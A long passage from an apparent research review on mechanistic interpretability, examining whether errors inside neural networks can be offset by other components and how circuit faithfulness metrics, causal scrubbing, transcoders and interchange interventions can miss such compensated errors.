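Asked to name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a person would first think of the singer, Stevie Wonder. Researchers call him the bridge entity because he connects the song to the mother. Some networks also represent the bridge entity. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that it becomes readable no later than the fifth layer of a model trained on two-step questions. The models in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) encode all the bridge entities and rely on them for the answer.

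*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) uses the term "shortcut" for cases in which a model answers the combined question correctly but fails one of the single questions behind it. Its interventions suggest that directly recalling the answer matters more in weaker models and on harder questions. A model that can't name the singer when asked may therefore still name the mother. Failing the single question doesn't show that the model represented the wrong singer while answering the combined one, because the single question is a separate input. The model may have represented no singer at all. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that language models commonly run simple heuristics alongside more principled mechanisms, so a second route to an answer would be unsurprising.

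The simplest way to test whether a model has a second route to its answer is to remove the intermediate step. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, did this with models that reason in a series of hidden states, called latent steps, instead of written words. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answers without latent steps. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) reports that one such model needed its latent steps for only 17 of 500 logic problems. The model favoured the final answer from the first step onward and didn't track the links that lead to it. If a model gives the same answer without any latent steps, a link missing from those steps isn't evidence that a component failed and another part of the network compensated.

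On arithmetic word problems, the same kinds of model did need some of their latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched these steps for a complete reference solution and found one for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model. The figures also depend heavily on what counts as a match. In one model, the search found the original reference solution for 54% of correct answers. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and letting the search take numbers straight from the question raised it to 93%. Many apparent gaps were therefore only differences from the solution the researchers expected.

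Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded step changed to match. For 67% of the same model's correct answers, they found a solution in which every step passed all three such checks. This makes coincidental matches unlikely, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the model uses the steps.

### Legal moves from a doubtful board

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced OthelloGPT, the Othello model that Goldstein and Levinstein describe. The version trained on randomly generated games ranked an illegal move first only 0.01% of the time. The classifiers that decode the board from its activations got 1.7% of squares wrong, or about one square per 64-square board, so the decoded board is typically slightly wrong even when the move is legal.

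Few of these mistakes need compensation, even if they are the network's and not the classifier's. A wrong square in one corner often doesn't affect whether a move in the opposite corner is legal. To find compensated errors, a researcher should keep only the positions where the network's legal move would be illegal on the decoded board, then change the doubtful square in the network's state and see whether the move changes.

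The network may also lack a consistent board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games. When two different openings led to the same board, this network could treat a move as legal after one and illegal after the other. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Cao and colleagues infer that a network can choose legal moves and have a readable board while probably relying on memorised patterns.

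Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested whether the decoded board affects a chess model's moves. They trained 24 models on sequences of moves and played them against opponents that made only legal moves but tried to provoke an illegal reply. One opponent always chose the move that made the decoded board least accurate. Against a model trained on ten million random games, it provoked an illegal reply in 54% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random and 97% for one that aimed directly at illegal replies. Making the decoded board less accurate was therefore a poor way to provoke illegal moves. When the model replied illegally to the first opponent, about 86% of those moves were also illegal on the decoded board, so the model wasn't choosing moves by that board.

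So when one of these models makes a legal move but its decoded board is wrong, that is better evidence that the model chose the move without relying on the board than that it compensated for an error in the board. This may not hold for boards decoded from earlier layers. Balogh and Jelasity decoded the board from the last layer, where the model may already have finished using it. Cao and colleagues also cite several studies that changed OthelloGPT's next move by editing its representation of the board.

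### A tag that removes an object from every box

The closest thing to a compensated error in a pretrained language model comes from a task using short stories about seven boxes. Each story describes what is in every box, then gives instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and the model has to state what one of the boxes contains. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, trained probes on the model's internal state just before the answer. For objects in the story, probes trained to identify which box an object was in were right less than 30% of the time, while probes trained only to detect whether it was in the box being asked about were right nearly 90% of the time. The model seems to gather the information it needs about one box when the question arrives, without ever representing the contents of all seven.

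Comparing decoded states with the truth can be misleading. On the same kind of task, a probe in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) decoded the contents first stated in the story with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but the updated contents with an accuracy of only 0.00 to 0.29. Such a probe may indicate that the jar is still in Box 2 when it has only decoded an accurate record of the opening sentence.

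Tang and colleagues then found that the models handle removal by tagging the word for the removed object, which makes them less likely to name that object in any box. Erasing the tag at this word made CodeLlama-13B name the object again. Information about the removal could also be read at the box's number, but erasing it there did not have this effect, so a network does not necessarily use all the information that can be read from its internal states.

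The tag does not depend on which box the instruction mentions, but the models still answer correctly because no story in the dataset has two objects of the same kind. Tang and colleagues wrote new stories in which the box matters. In one set, the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove it from Box 0, where there is no hat. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of these stories, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the tag made the models include the hat again in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's.

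On the original stories, nothing in the network offsets the tag. If there is only one jar and someone removes it, the jar is in none of the boxes, so a tag that means "gone from everywhere" is still true. The tag is a dormant fault, like the one in the heating program when the omitted reading was 0.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model treats an instruction to move an object, such as "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", as a removal plus an addition, with a tag on the apple that suppresses it and a tag on Box 1 that marks the apple as there. If the first tag applies to every box, it lowers the score of "apple" even when the question is about Box 1, and the second tag has to outweigh it. That would be a compensated error in ordinary use, at least if the first tag's function is to mark where the apple no longer is. A researcher could test this by erasing only the first tag and asking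 about Box 1. If the score of "apple" rises, the tag had been lowering it.

### Correct answers to corrupted prompts

Networks sometimes answer correctly even when their input has been corrupted. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied this in two small transformers without MLPs, trained on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and in five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They replaced numbers in the sequences. In ordinary prompts, they deleted, replaced or misspelled words, or inserted irrelevant sentences. None of these changes altered the correct answer, and the models often still gave it, though less often as the corruption increased.

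To find where the corruption mattered, Garg and Beck ran a model on a corrupted prompt and replaced its states at some positions with those from the clean prompt. In the first layer of the larger of the small models, replacing the state at a corrupted position changed the right answer's score about 20 times as much as replacing the state at an uncorrupted position. By the fourth or fifth layer, replacing states at uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and in late layers nearly all the effect was at the final position, where the model gives its answer. The pretrained models showed the same shift.

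The shift shows where information about the corruption goes, but it doesn't show that any component corrects anything. Any change to an early word has to reach the final position to affect the answer. The measure also uses the absolute change in the score, so it doesn't distinguish harmful differences from helpful ones.

Garg and Beck also trained a probe to predict, from the state after the first layer, whether a pretrained model would fail on a corrupted prompt. Its mean AUC was 0.78, so it gave a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success 78% of the time. The probe could help people decide which answers to check. It is weaker evidence about errors inside the network, because the AUC pools light and heavy corruption, and the probe may partly be measuring how corrupted the prompt is.

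A state that differs from the one produced by the clean prompt isn't necessarily wrong. If the prompt reads "2, 4, 6, 0, 10", a component that represents the fourth number as 0 represents the prompt accurately. A component that represented it as 8 would be representing what the writer probably meant. Unlike in the ablation experiments, where a part failed on a sound input, every part here may be working properly on a bad input.

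Whether any part errs depends on its job. Suppose one component's job is to give the step of the sequence, but it uses only the third and fourth numbers. It would output −6 when the step is +2. If components that use intact pairs outweighed it, this would be a natural version of Case A, the outvoted detector. Garg and Beck's experiment compares positions and doesn't identify components with such jobs. The small models were also trained only on clean sequences, so on the selection view nothing in them has the function of repairing corrupted ones. Further training could change that. After the larger of the small models was trained on sequences with half their numbers corrupted, it could still answer half the questions correctly at 90% corruption, up from 40%.

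### How much direct evidence there is

There is almost no direct evidence of naturally compensated errors. To establish one, a researcher would have to take an ordinary input that an undamaged network answers correctly and show that a component's state is wrong by some defensible standard, that the network uses that state, and that something identifiable offsets the error. None of these studies shows all three for even one such input.

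Few researchers have looked for such errors, so we can't infer much from the lack of evidence about how often they occur. Most of these studies use correct answers to learn how a network succeeds, and attribute any failure to find an intermediate value to the limits of the decoder. They report averages over hundreds of inputs, which would hide a few real errors. Researchers can already test individual cases by transplanting or erasing states, but they have used these methods mainly to confirm that a decoded state matters, and seldom to find out what a state holds when its decoded value doesn't match the expected one.

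## Testing an explanation by the network's outputs

Researchers usually test whether a circuit explains a behaviour by running the circuit alone. They ablate everything outside it, give it the same inputs as the full network and compare the outputs. Faithfulness is the measure of how closely an explanation matches the network it explains. The usual scores can miss errors that something else offsets. They can also miss clear differences in the answers, because they average over many inputs.

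### How researchers score a circuit

The usual formula is

F = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty).

Each term is an average margin in favour of the right answer, and "empty" is the network with every component ablated. F is 0 if the circuit's average margin equals the empty network's and 1 if it equals the full network's. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that search for circuits, uses this ratio. A circuit can score 1 without matching the full network on any input, although *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a score of 1 as "identical behavior".

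| Input | Full network's margin | Circuit's margin | Empty network's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +5 | +3 | 0 |
| Second | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | +2 | +2 | 0 |

Here F = (2 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 1. The circuit's margin is 2 too low on the first input and 2 too high on the second. On the second input, the circuit answers correctly and the network doesn't.

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) instead calculates the ratio for each prompt and then averages the ratios. In the example, the ratios are 3/5 and −1, so the average is −0.2. This reveals the mismatch, but errors can still cancel out in other cases, since ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 average to 1. The ratio can also become very large on a prompt where the full network's margin is close to zero.

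The score for the Mary and John circuit depends on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average margin by the full network's, without subtracting the empty baseline, and got 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, report a substantially higher figure when a percentage is calculated for each prompt and then averaged. Some prompts had percentages in the tens of thousands. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

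Averaging the size of the difference on each input stops opposite errors from cancelling. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) includes this as one option. In the example, the average is 2, and it would be zero only if the margins matched on both inputs.

### False hypotheses that pass on average

Cancellation also affects causal scrubbing, a more demanding test that Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) introduced. The researcher hypothesizes what information each part of a network passes on, then replaces each part's state with its state on another input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. For example, if a part only registers whether a number is at least 3, its state on 5 should be interchangeable with its state on 8. If the hypothesis is true, these swaps should leave the network's average loss unchanged.

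Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small computational graphs whose workings they knew. It worked well on a graph that added four digits in a particular order, where hypotheses that got more of the order wrong had a higher loss. But some false hypotheses passed on other graphs.

In one example, the input is two bits and the right answer is 1 if they differ. The graph returns the first bit, while the false hypothesis is that it returns the second. The test may therefore swap any two inputs with the same second bit.

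| Input | Right answer | Graph's answer | Loss | Average loss after swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The swaps raise the graph's loss on two inputs and lower it on the other two, so the average stays at 0.5 and the hypothesis passes.

That graph is no better than chance, but the graph in the second example does fairly well. It adds up a list of numbers, and its total is always 2 too high. The last number is either +1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that the graph ignores it. Half the swaps leave the last number unchanged. A quarter change +1 to −1, which lowers the total by 2 and makes it correct. The other quarter change −1 to +1, which increases the error to 4. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis passes. It passes partly because the test itself creates compensated errors, in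 which a wrong last number cancels the graph's own mistake.

Scheurer and colleagues expect cancellation to be more common when a network performs badly, because a swap then has more room to improve its answers. This reasoning holds for scores that have a best possible value. But a margin can always increase, so the differences can cancel in F even if the network answers every prompt correctly.

### Whether scoring each input separately is enough

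Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual inputs, which exposes both false hypotheses. In the first example, the loss changes by 0.5 on every input. In the second, the average error falls from 2 to 1 for lists ending in +1 and rises from 2 to 3 for lists ending in −1.

One reader of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* suggested averaging the absolute change in loss, but suspected that this would still miss two causes that exactly opposed each other on a single input. The reader thought such cases would be rarer in practice, but they are the ones that matter for compensated errors. No way of combining scores across inputs can reveal a cancellation within one input.

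Another suggestion was to judge a hypothesis by the worst swap it allows. This prevents a gain on one input from hiding a loss on another, although a reader pointed out that the worst case gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. A third suggestion was to compare the two sets of outputs with each other rather than comparing each with the right answers. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is never negative, so differences on separate inputs can't cancel out.

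Chan and colleagues preferred averages because a full comparison would require explaining random noise, such as the outputs of an untrained network, which does nothing interesting. A reader replied that something with no net effect on the test inputs may be crucial, or harmful, on other inputs. Averages are reasonable for explaining a network's average performance. But they can hide the few inputs on which a component goes wrong, so the reply is more persuasive when the question is whether the component is working properly.

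Chan and colleagues make an exception for errors that a network actively compensates for, which they think the explanation must describe. Case C, where a second unit flags "lens" as an exception, shows why. If a hypothesis treats the flag as noise, the test will usually replace the flag's state for "lens" with its state for an ordinary word, so the flag will be off and the network will call "lens" plural. Causal scrubbing can expose a compensated error in this way if the hypothesis separates the error from what offsets it. If the hypothesis treats the detector and the flag as a single part, the test swaps them together and the answer stays right.

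The result also depends on which inputs a researcher tests. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that a circuit may match a network on one input while computing a very different function. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which published circuits did worst. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others, which supplied the replacement states, and measured the KL divergence for all million pairs. For the circuit for Mary and John, the average was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts outside the circuit may be dormant in most contexts but active in romantic ones. A circuit for comparing years did better, and its top answer matched the network's even in the ten worst cases.

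### Answers that the network gets wrong

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether circuits reproduce a network's mistakes. They divided prompts by whether the full network answered correctly, then measured how often a circuit gave the same answer as the network in each group. Agreement on the prompts the network gets wrong, where the circuit has to give the same wrong answer, is called error agreement.

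GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts like the one about Mary and John. Zhang and colleagues tested what they call the manual circuit, which is Wang and colleagues' circuit, and circuits from three automated methods. ACDC removes connections that hardly affect the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. The table gives the results for tests that used averages as the replacement states.

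| Circuit | F | Agreement when the network is right | Agreement when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The manual circuit has a nearly perfect F, but when GPT-2 small gives the wrong name, the circuit usually gives the right one. Overall agreement would hardly reveal this problem either, because the network makes so few mistakes on this task that always choosing the right name would match its answer 99.1% of the time. All three automated search methods tried to match the network's full output distribution, including its mistakes, so the cause is not simply that they rewarded right answers.

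The circuits may disagree with the network on its mistakes simply because the wrong name leads narrowly. If it leads by only 0.2 logits, a small difference between the circuit and the network can reverse the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by matching each mistake with a correct answer whose lead was within 0.1 logits, which was possible for 805 of the 884 mistakes. The manual circuit still agreed with the network on 94.9% of the matched correct answers but only 14.8% of the mistakes. For EAP-IG, matching reduced the gap in agreement from 57 percentage points to 39.5. A gap remained for all four circuits under each of three kinds of ablation, so narrow leads explain only part of it.

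### When the gap closes

The results were different on some other tasks. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in a Llama model reproduced 80.0% of the model's right answers and 54.9% of its wrong ones. Among right answers chosen by margins similar to those of the wrong ones, the circuit reproduced only 46.7%. It was bad at reproducing answers chosen by a small margin, whether they were right or wrong.

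Another exception came from a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. One EAP-IG circuit reproduced a larger share of the model's mistakes (69.4%) than of its right answers (65.6%). A smaller gap between the two doesn't always mean that a circuit reproduces mistakes better. When Zhang and colleagues changed the kind of ablation for the manual circuit on this task, the gap fell from 41.3 to 8.2 points, mainly because agreement on right answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

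The model for Python makes mistakes on about a third of prompts, which gave the search many examples of them. But having many examples doesn't guarantee that a circuit will reproduce a model's mistakes. A Gemma model got 38.4% of the science questions used in the search wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced only 54.4% of its wrong answers on new questions, compared with 80.3% of its right ones. On the task with Mary and John, giving mistakes half the total weight in an ACDC search raised agreement on mistakes from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

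### Putting back the omitted heads

Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to add to the manual circuit to find out what it was missing. They counted the same head at different token positions as separate additions and chose 63 in total. They then tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts. GPT-2 small got 225 of those prompts wrong.

The additions raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random additions of a similar structure gave error agreement of 17% to 41%, so some of the improvement would come from almost any addition, but most depends on which heads are added. When the original circuit's scores were shifted towards the repeated name until it lost as many right answers as the extension did, it reproduced only 20.4% of the mistakes.

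One example is "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", where the right answer is "Sara" but the network ranks "Courtney" higher. The added heads carry information about the object (the bone) to the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name-movers away from the repeated name. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with what the added heads would have carried for "snack", the extended circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts whose mistakes it had newly reproduced. When they also held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. On some other prompts, early heads changed the representation of the right name, so the name-movers retrieved less of it and the negative name-movers retrieved more.

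The object doesn't affect who receives it, and Wang and colleagues don't mention it in their account of the task. The results fit uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that some objects activate parts outside the circuit. They also suggest how a nearly perfect average can hide a component's influence. If the right name usually leads by about 3.5, a push of 1 towards the wrong name doesn't change most answers, but it reverses the few in which the lead would otherwise be below 1. A circuit that omits the push will then agree with the network on almost every prompt but fail to reproduce the mistakes that the push causes.

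The same push may be a compensated error on prompts the network gets right. The small fall in agreement on right answers means the extended circuit chose the wrong name on 106 more of these prompts than the original circuit did. The full network contains the same heads and still chose the right name, so something outside the extended circuit must have led it to the right name. Perhaps the omitted parts normally outweigh the push. A researcher could check by restoring these parts one at a time on those 106 prompts to see which bring back the right name.

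But the test may also have caused the wrong answers, because ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the heads inside it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that this can distort comparisons between circuits. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four search methods, checking which circuit agreed more often with the network's answers on new prompts. A score based on KL divergence ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. They then selected 100 persistent cases and restored some of the signals the intact network would have supplied, which reversed the wrong ranking in 96. So before calling any of the 106 wrong answers a compensated error, a researcher should check that the added heads also push towards the wrong name in the intact network.

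### Errors that never reach the answer

Error agreement is measured only on prompts the network answers wrongly, so it is undefined if there are none. If a component errs but the network still answers correctly, the prompt falls in the group of right answers, where a circuit passes if it gives the right answer for any reason.

In Case A, two accurate detectors outvote a third that writes +1 on "lens". Suppose a researcher proposes a circuit that contains only one of the accurate detectors, and tests it by replacing the other two detectors' outputs with zero. Zero is about the average output of each if singulars and plurals are equally common and words like "lens" are rare. The table shows the resulting totals.

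| Word | Full network | Circuit with one accurate detector |
|---|---|---|
| "lens" | −1 | −1 |
| "dog" | −3 | −1 |
| "cats" | +3 | +1 |

The circuit gives the same answer as the network on every word. Its total also matches the network's exactly on "lens", the only word here on which a component errs, because the two omitted detectors write +1 and −1, which cancel. Comparing the totals word by word would therefore show a perfect match on "lens" and mismatches on the ordinary words. The researcher could tell from the mismatches that the circuit had left something out, but not that any omitted part was wrong.

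A circuit with only the errant detector would classify "lens" as plural, so the output test would expose the error. The same is true in Case D, where an unrelated unit happens to cancel the detector's mistake, but a circuit with both parts would pass. An output test can therefore reveal a compensated error if the circuit includes the faulty component without the one that offsets it, but can miss the error if the circuit includes both or neither.

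Output scores are often not enough to determine which components belong in a circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model copies a token from earlier in a sequence. Circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but each worked almost as well on the other kind of token. Even repeated searches with the same kind of token found different circuits. If one circuit contains a malfunctioning component and whatever offsets it, and another contains neither, their output scores may give no reason to prefer either circuit.

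The scores also depend on how strictly the researcher excludes the rest of the network. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all of a selected component's outgoing connections, rather than only those the search selected, could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The extra connections may carry signals that offset a component's error, so a circuit can pass this looser test even if the connections that compensate for the error are missing from its list.

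## Testing an explanation by the network's internal states

An explanation can match every answer a network gives even if it leaves out both a faulty component and whatever compensates for it. A natural remedy is to compare the explanation's intermediate steps with the network's as well. This exposes many more errors, but it also turns up mismatches that aren't errors, so someone has to decide which mismatches should count.

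### Matching the steps as well as the answer

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, distinguishes behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate states also match the network's. At every layer i, the state sᵢ implied by the explanation should be close to the network's own state xᵢ, over some stated range of inputs. The explanation therefore has to be definite enough to run like a program, and each of its stages needs a location in the network.

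Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this standard with an argument from the philosophy of science: the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. Similarly, an explanation that correctly predicts a network's state at one layer after another is probably close to what the network does, provided interventions show that the network uses those states.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, restate the definition but doubt that layers are the right places to look. The same computation can often take one layer or several, so the number of steps may reflect how someone built the network rather than how it solves the task. They propose a stricter standard, compositional faithfulness, which applies to every component that the explanation covers. From the explanation alone, one must be able to reconstruct what each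 component does, so that

d(f, f*) ≤ ε.

Here f is what the component computes, f* is the reconstruction, d measures how far apart they are, and ε is a tolerance.

The choice of d matters for rare errors. Suppose a detector is supposed, under some explanation, to write +1 for plurals and −1 for singulars. It does this on 999 words but writes +1 on the singular "lens". If d is the largest difference on any word, it is 2. If d is the average difference, it is 0.002. With a tolerance of 0.1, the explanation fails if d is the largest difference but passes if d is the average, so averaging can hide an internal error just as it can hide a wrong answer.

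### Replacements that reach the answer another way

A transcoder is a simpler network trained to predict a layer's output from its input while keeping few of its own units, called features, active at once. Researchers study the features in place of the original neurons, assuming that both compute the output in the same way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, shows how this assumption can fail.

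Olah's network replaces every number in a list with its absolute value. It handles each number separately, with one neuron for positive values and another for negative ones:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Transcoders that learned from random lists easily found the same solution. Olah then made one particular list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the training data. Now the transcoder developed a feature that recognises this list and writes the whole answer at once. The sparsity penalty favours such a feature, because one active feature costs less than three. But the network has nothing like it and treats the list as it treats any other.

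On the repeated list, the transcoder's output is right, so comparing states from layer to layer would not show any difference between it and the network. The difference appears when the input changes slightly. Suppose the feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result in all three places. On 1, 1, 1 it correctly writes 1, 1, 1. If the second number rises to 1.1, the feature writes 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, whereas the network writes 1, 1.1, 1.

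Olah therefore tried penalising differences between the two Jacobians, which are tables of how strongly each output responds to each input. The penalty removed the memorising feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah advises against requiring the Jacobians to match exactly, because real networks seem to spread a feature over several neurons that also help to represent other things, and this blurs the Jacobian in ways that an explanation needn't reproduce.

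A cross-layer transcoder can depart further from the original network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how a feature that reads from one layer can write to the output of that layer and every later one. Researchers replace all the MLPs with such features and trace circuits through the resulting replacement model. When they study a single prompt, they keep the original network's attention weights and add a correction at each layer for the features' errors. These corrections make the replacement model match the original exactly, so the match is no evidence that the features work as the MLPs do. When features replaced the MLPs' outputs completely, the top prediction agreed with the original's on only about half of the prompts.

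Other replacement models do better. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and infers that a poor replacement can't explain why one type of circuit was missing in that model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects to calling any transcoder faithful just because its outputs match. Matching outputs are evidence about behaviour, so they can't distinguish between mechanisms that behave alike.

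A close match at each layer isn't enough either. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, warns that small errors can compound over 16 layers and four rounds of processing until the picture changes substantially, although its own pictures stayed much the same. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that how well a method reproduces single layers may not match how well it replaces the whole model. An explanation therefore needs to be tested on both internal states and outputs.

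*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, demonstrates the problem in a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder rewrote a circuit with several steps as a sum of single steps, yet its behaviour still matched the network's. For example, a network might check whether switches 1 and 2 differ and whether switches 3 and 4 differ, then whether both results are "yes". Only four of the sixteen settings pass. A cross-layer transcoder can assign one feature to each of those four settings, and each feature can write the final result directly, so the second step disappears. The paper finds that common sparsity penalties can encourage such rewriting, which makes sense because a feature that is already active can write to a later layer without adding to the number of active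 features.

An explanation of this kind cannot represent a compensated error. If it goes from "lens" to "singular" in one step, it includes neither the detector's +1 nor anything that offsets it. It is uncertain how often this happens in language models. In the conference paper's preliminary evidence, single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes suggested sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. A test in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) is more encouraging about single-layer transcoders. In a model with known features, the vectors that the transcoder's features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for sparse autoencoders, which learn to reproduce a layer's activations from those same activations.

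### Scoring "the detector tracks number"

The four versions of the plural network show how much the verdict on an explanation depends on the test. One explanation is that the detector tracks grammatical number, writing +1 for plurals and −1 for singulars, and that the network uses this signal to classify nouns. In Case A, the explanation covers three such detectors, whose outputs the network adds.

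For "lens", the explanation predicts that the detector writes −1 and the network outputs "singular". In all four cases, the detector writes +1 and the network still outputs "singular", so the explanation passes if a researcher compares only answers but fails if the researcher compares raw states.

Counting Case B as a failure seems too harsh, because subtracting 2 from the detector's output gives the predicted value on every noun. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives a formal reason to allow this subtraction. If an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network, it remains one when someone redescribes the network's states in a reversible way. No such redescription helps in the other three cases, where the detector outputs +1 on both "lens" and "cats". Any fixed rule for reading the detector alone must then give the two words the same value.

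An interchange intervention copies the detector's state on "lens" into a run on another word. In Cases A, C and D, the other word can be "cup". Both words are singular, so the explanation predicts that the answer will stay "singular". In Case B, the detector already writes +1 on "cup", so the swap would change nothing. "Cats" is a better choice there because the answer should change to "singular".

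| Case | Answers | Raw states | States after a fixed rescaling | Predicted total after the swap | Actual total after the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, outvoted | pass | fail | fail | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | +1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | pass |
| B, constant offset | pass | fail | pass | −1 | +1 − 2 = −1 | pass |
| C, flagged exception | pass | fail | fail | −1 | +1 | fail |
| D, chance cancellation | pass | fail | fail | −1 + 0 = −1 | +1 + 0 = +1 | fail |

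In Case C, "cup" doesn't activate the flag, so the consumer leaves the +1 as it is. In Case D, the unrelated unit writes 0 on "cup" and offsets nothing. Both networks now answer "plural".

Case A passes the swap test only because the test measures only answers. The total is −1 where the explanation predicts −3, so anyone who records the margin will notice the error. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) similarly recommends recording internal states during an intervention as well as the final readout.

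A second swap makes the error in Case A change the answer. The network runs on "cup", but the errant detector gets its state from "lens" and one of the accurate detectors gets its state from "cats". The explanation predicts a total of −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, or "singular". The actual total is +1 + 1 − 1 = +1, or "plural". As in conditional co-ablation, one component's effect becomes visible when another no longer masks it.

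Copying the detector's state together with the state of whatever offsets it hides the error, as with the two inverted comparisons. The word "cup" gets a total of −1 in both Case C and Case D, so both cases pass. Testing other singular nouns in -s, such as "bus", would distinguish the reliable pair in Case C from the lucky one in Case D.

### When a swap succeeds for the wrong reason

Passing a swap test doesn't prove that the explanation is right. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parasite Features* that a feature has an input side, which determines its value, and an output side, which determines what the value does. A search for the best direction in activation space can join the input side of one feature to the output side of another. They demonstrated this with the absurd rule that men take singular verbs and women take plural ones, so "The woman next to the counter" should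 continue with "are". The language model Pythia-1B doesn't follow this rule, but the search still found an intervention that strongly shifted the model's choice of verb in the way the rule predicts.

They found a more plausible impostor when they studied how a model adds numbers. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. In Llama-3.1-8B, they located two dimensions of the activation space that let them control this carry. But when they removed those dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This suggests that the model doesn't use those dimensions for addition. The researchers acknowledge that other components may have compensated for the removal, which would also explain the small drop.

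In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied the problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models, so they knew the pathways were there. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so they don't affect the models' ordinary answers, but an intervention can activate them. Liu and Chen then ran an optimised search for effective interventions on a task of choosing "he" or "she". For the kinds of pathway that show up in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions worked mostly through the hidden pathways.

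The danger that a successful intervention depends on later neurons leaving their normal ranges seems to vary between unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions did. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a verb-agreement task, but the search for those interventions had to avoid the directions the model most plausibly uses.

### Harmless mismatches and flexible decoders

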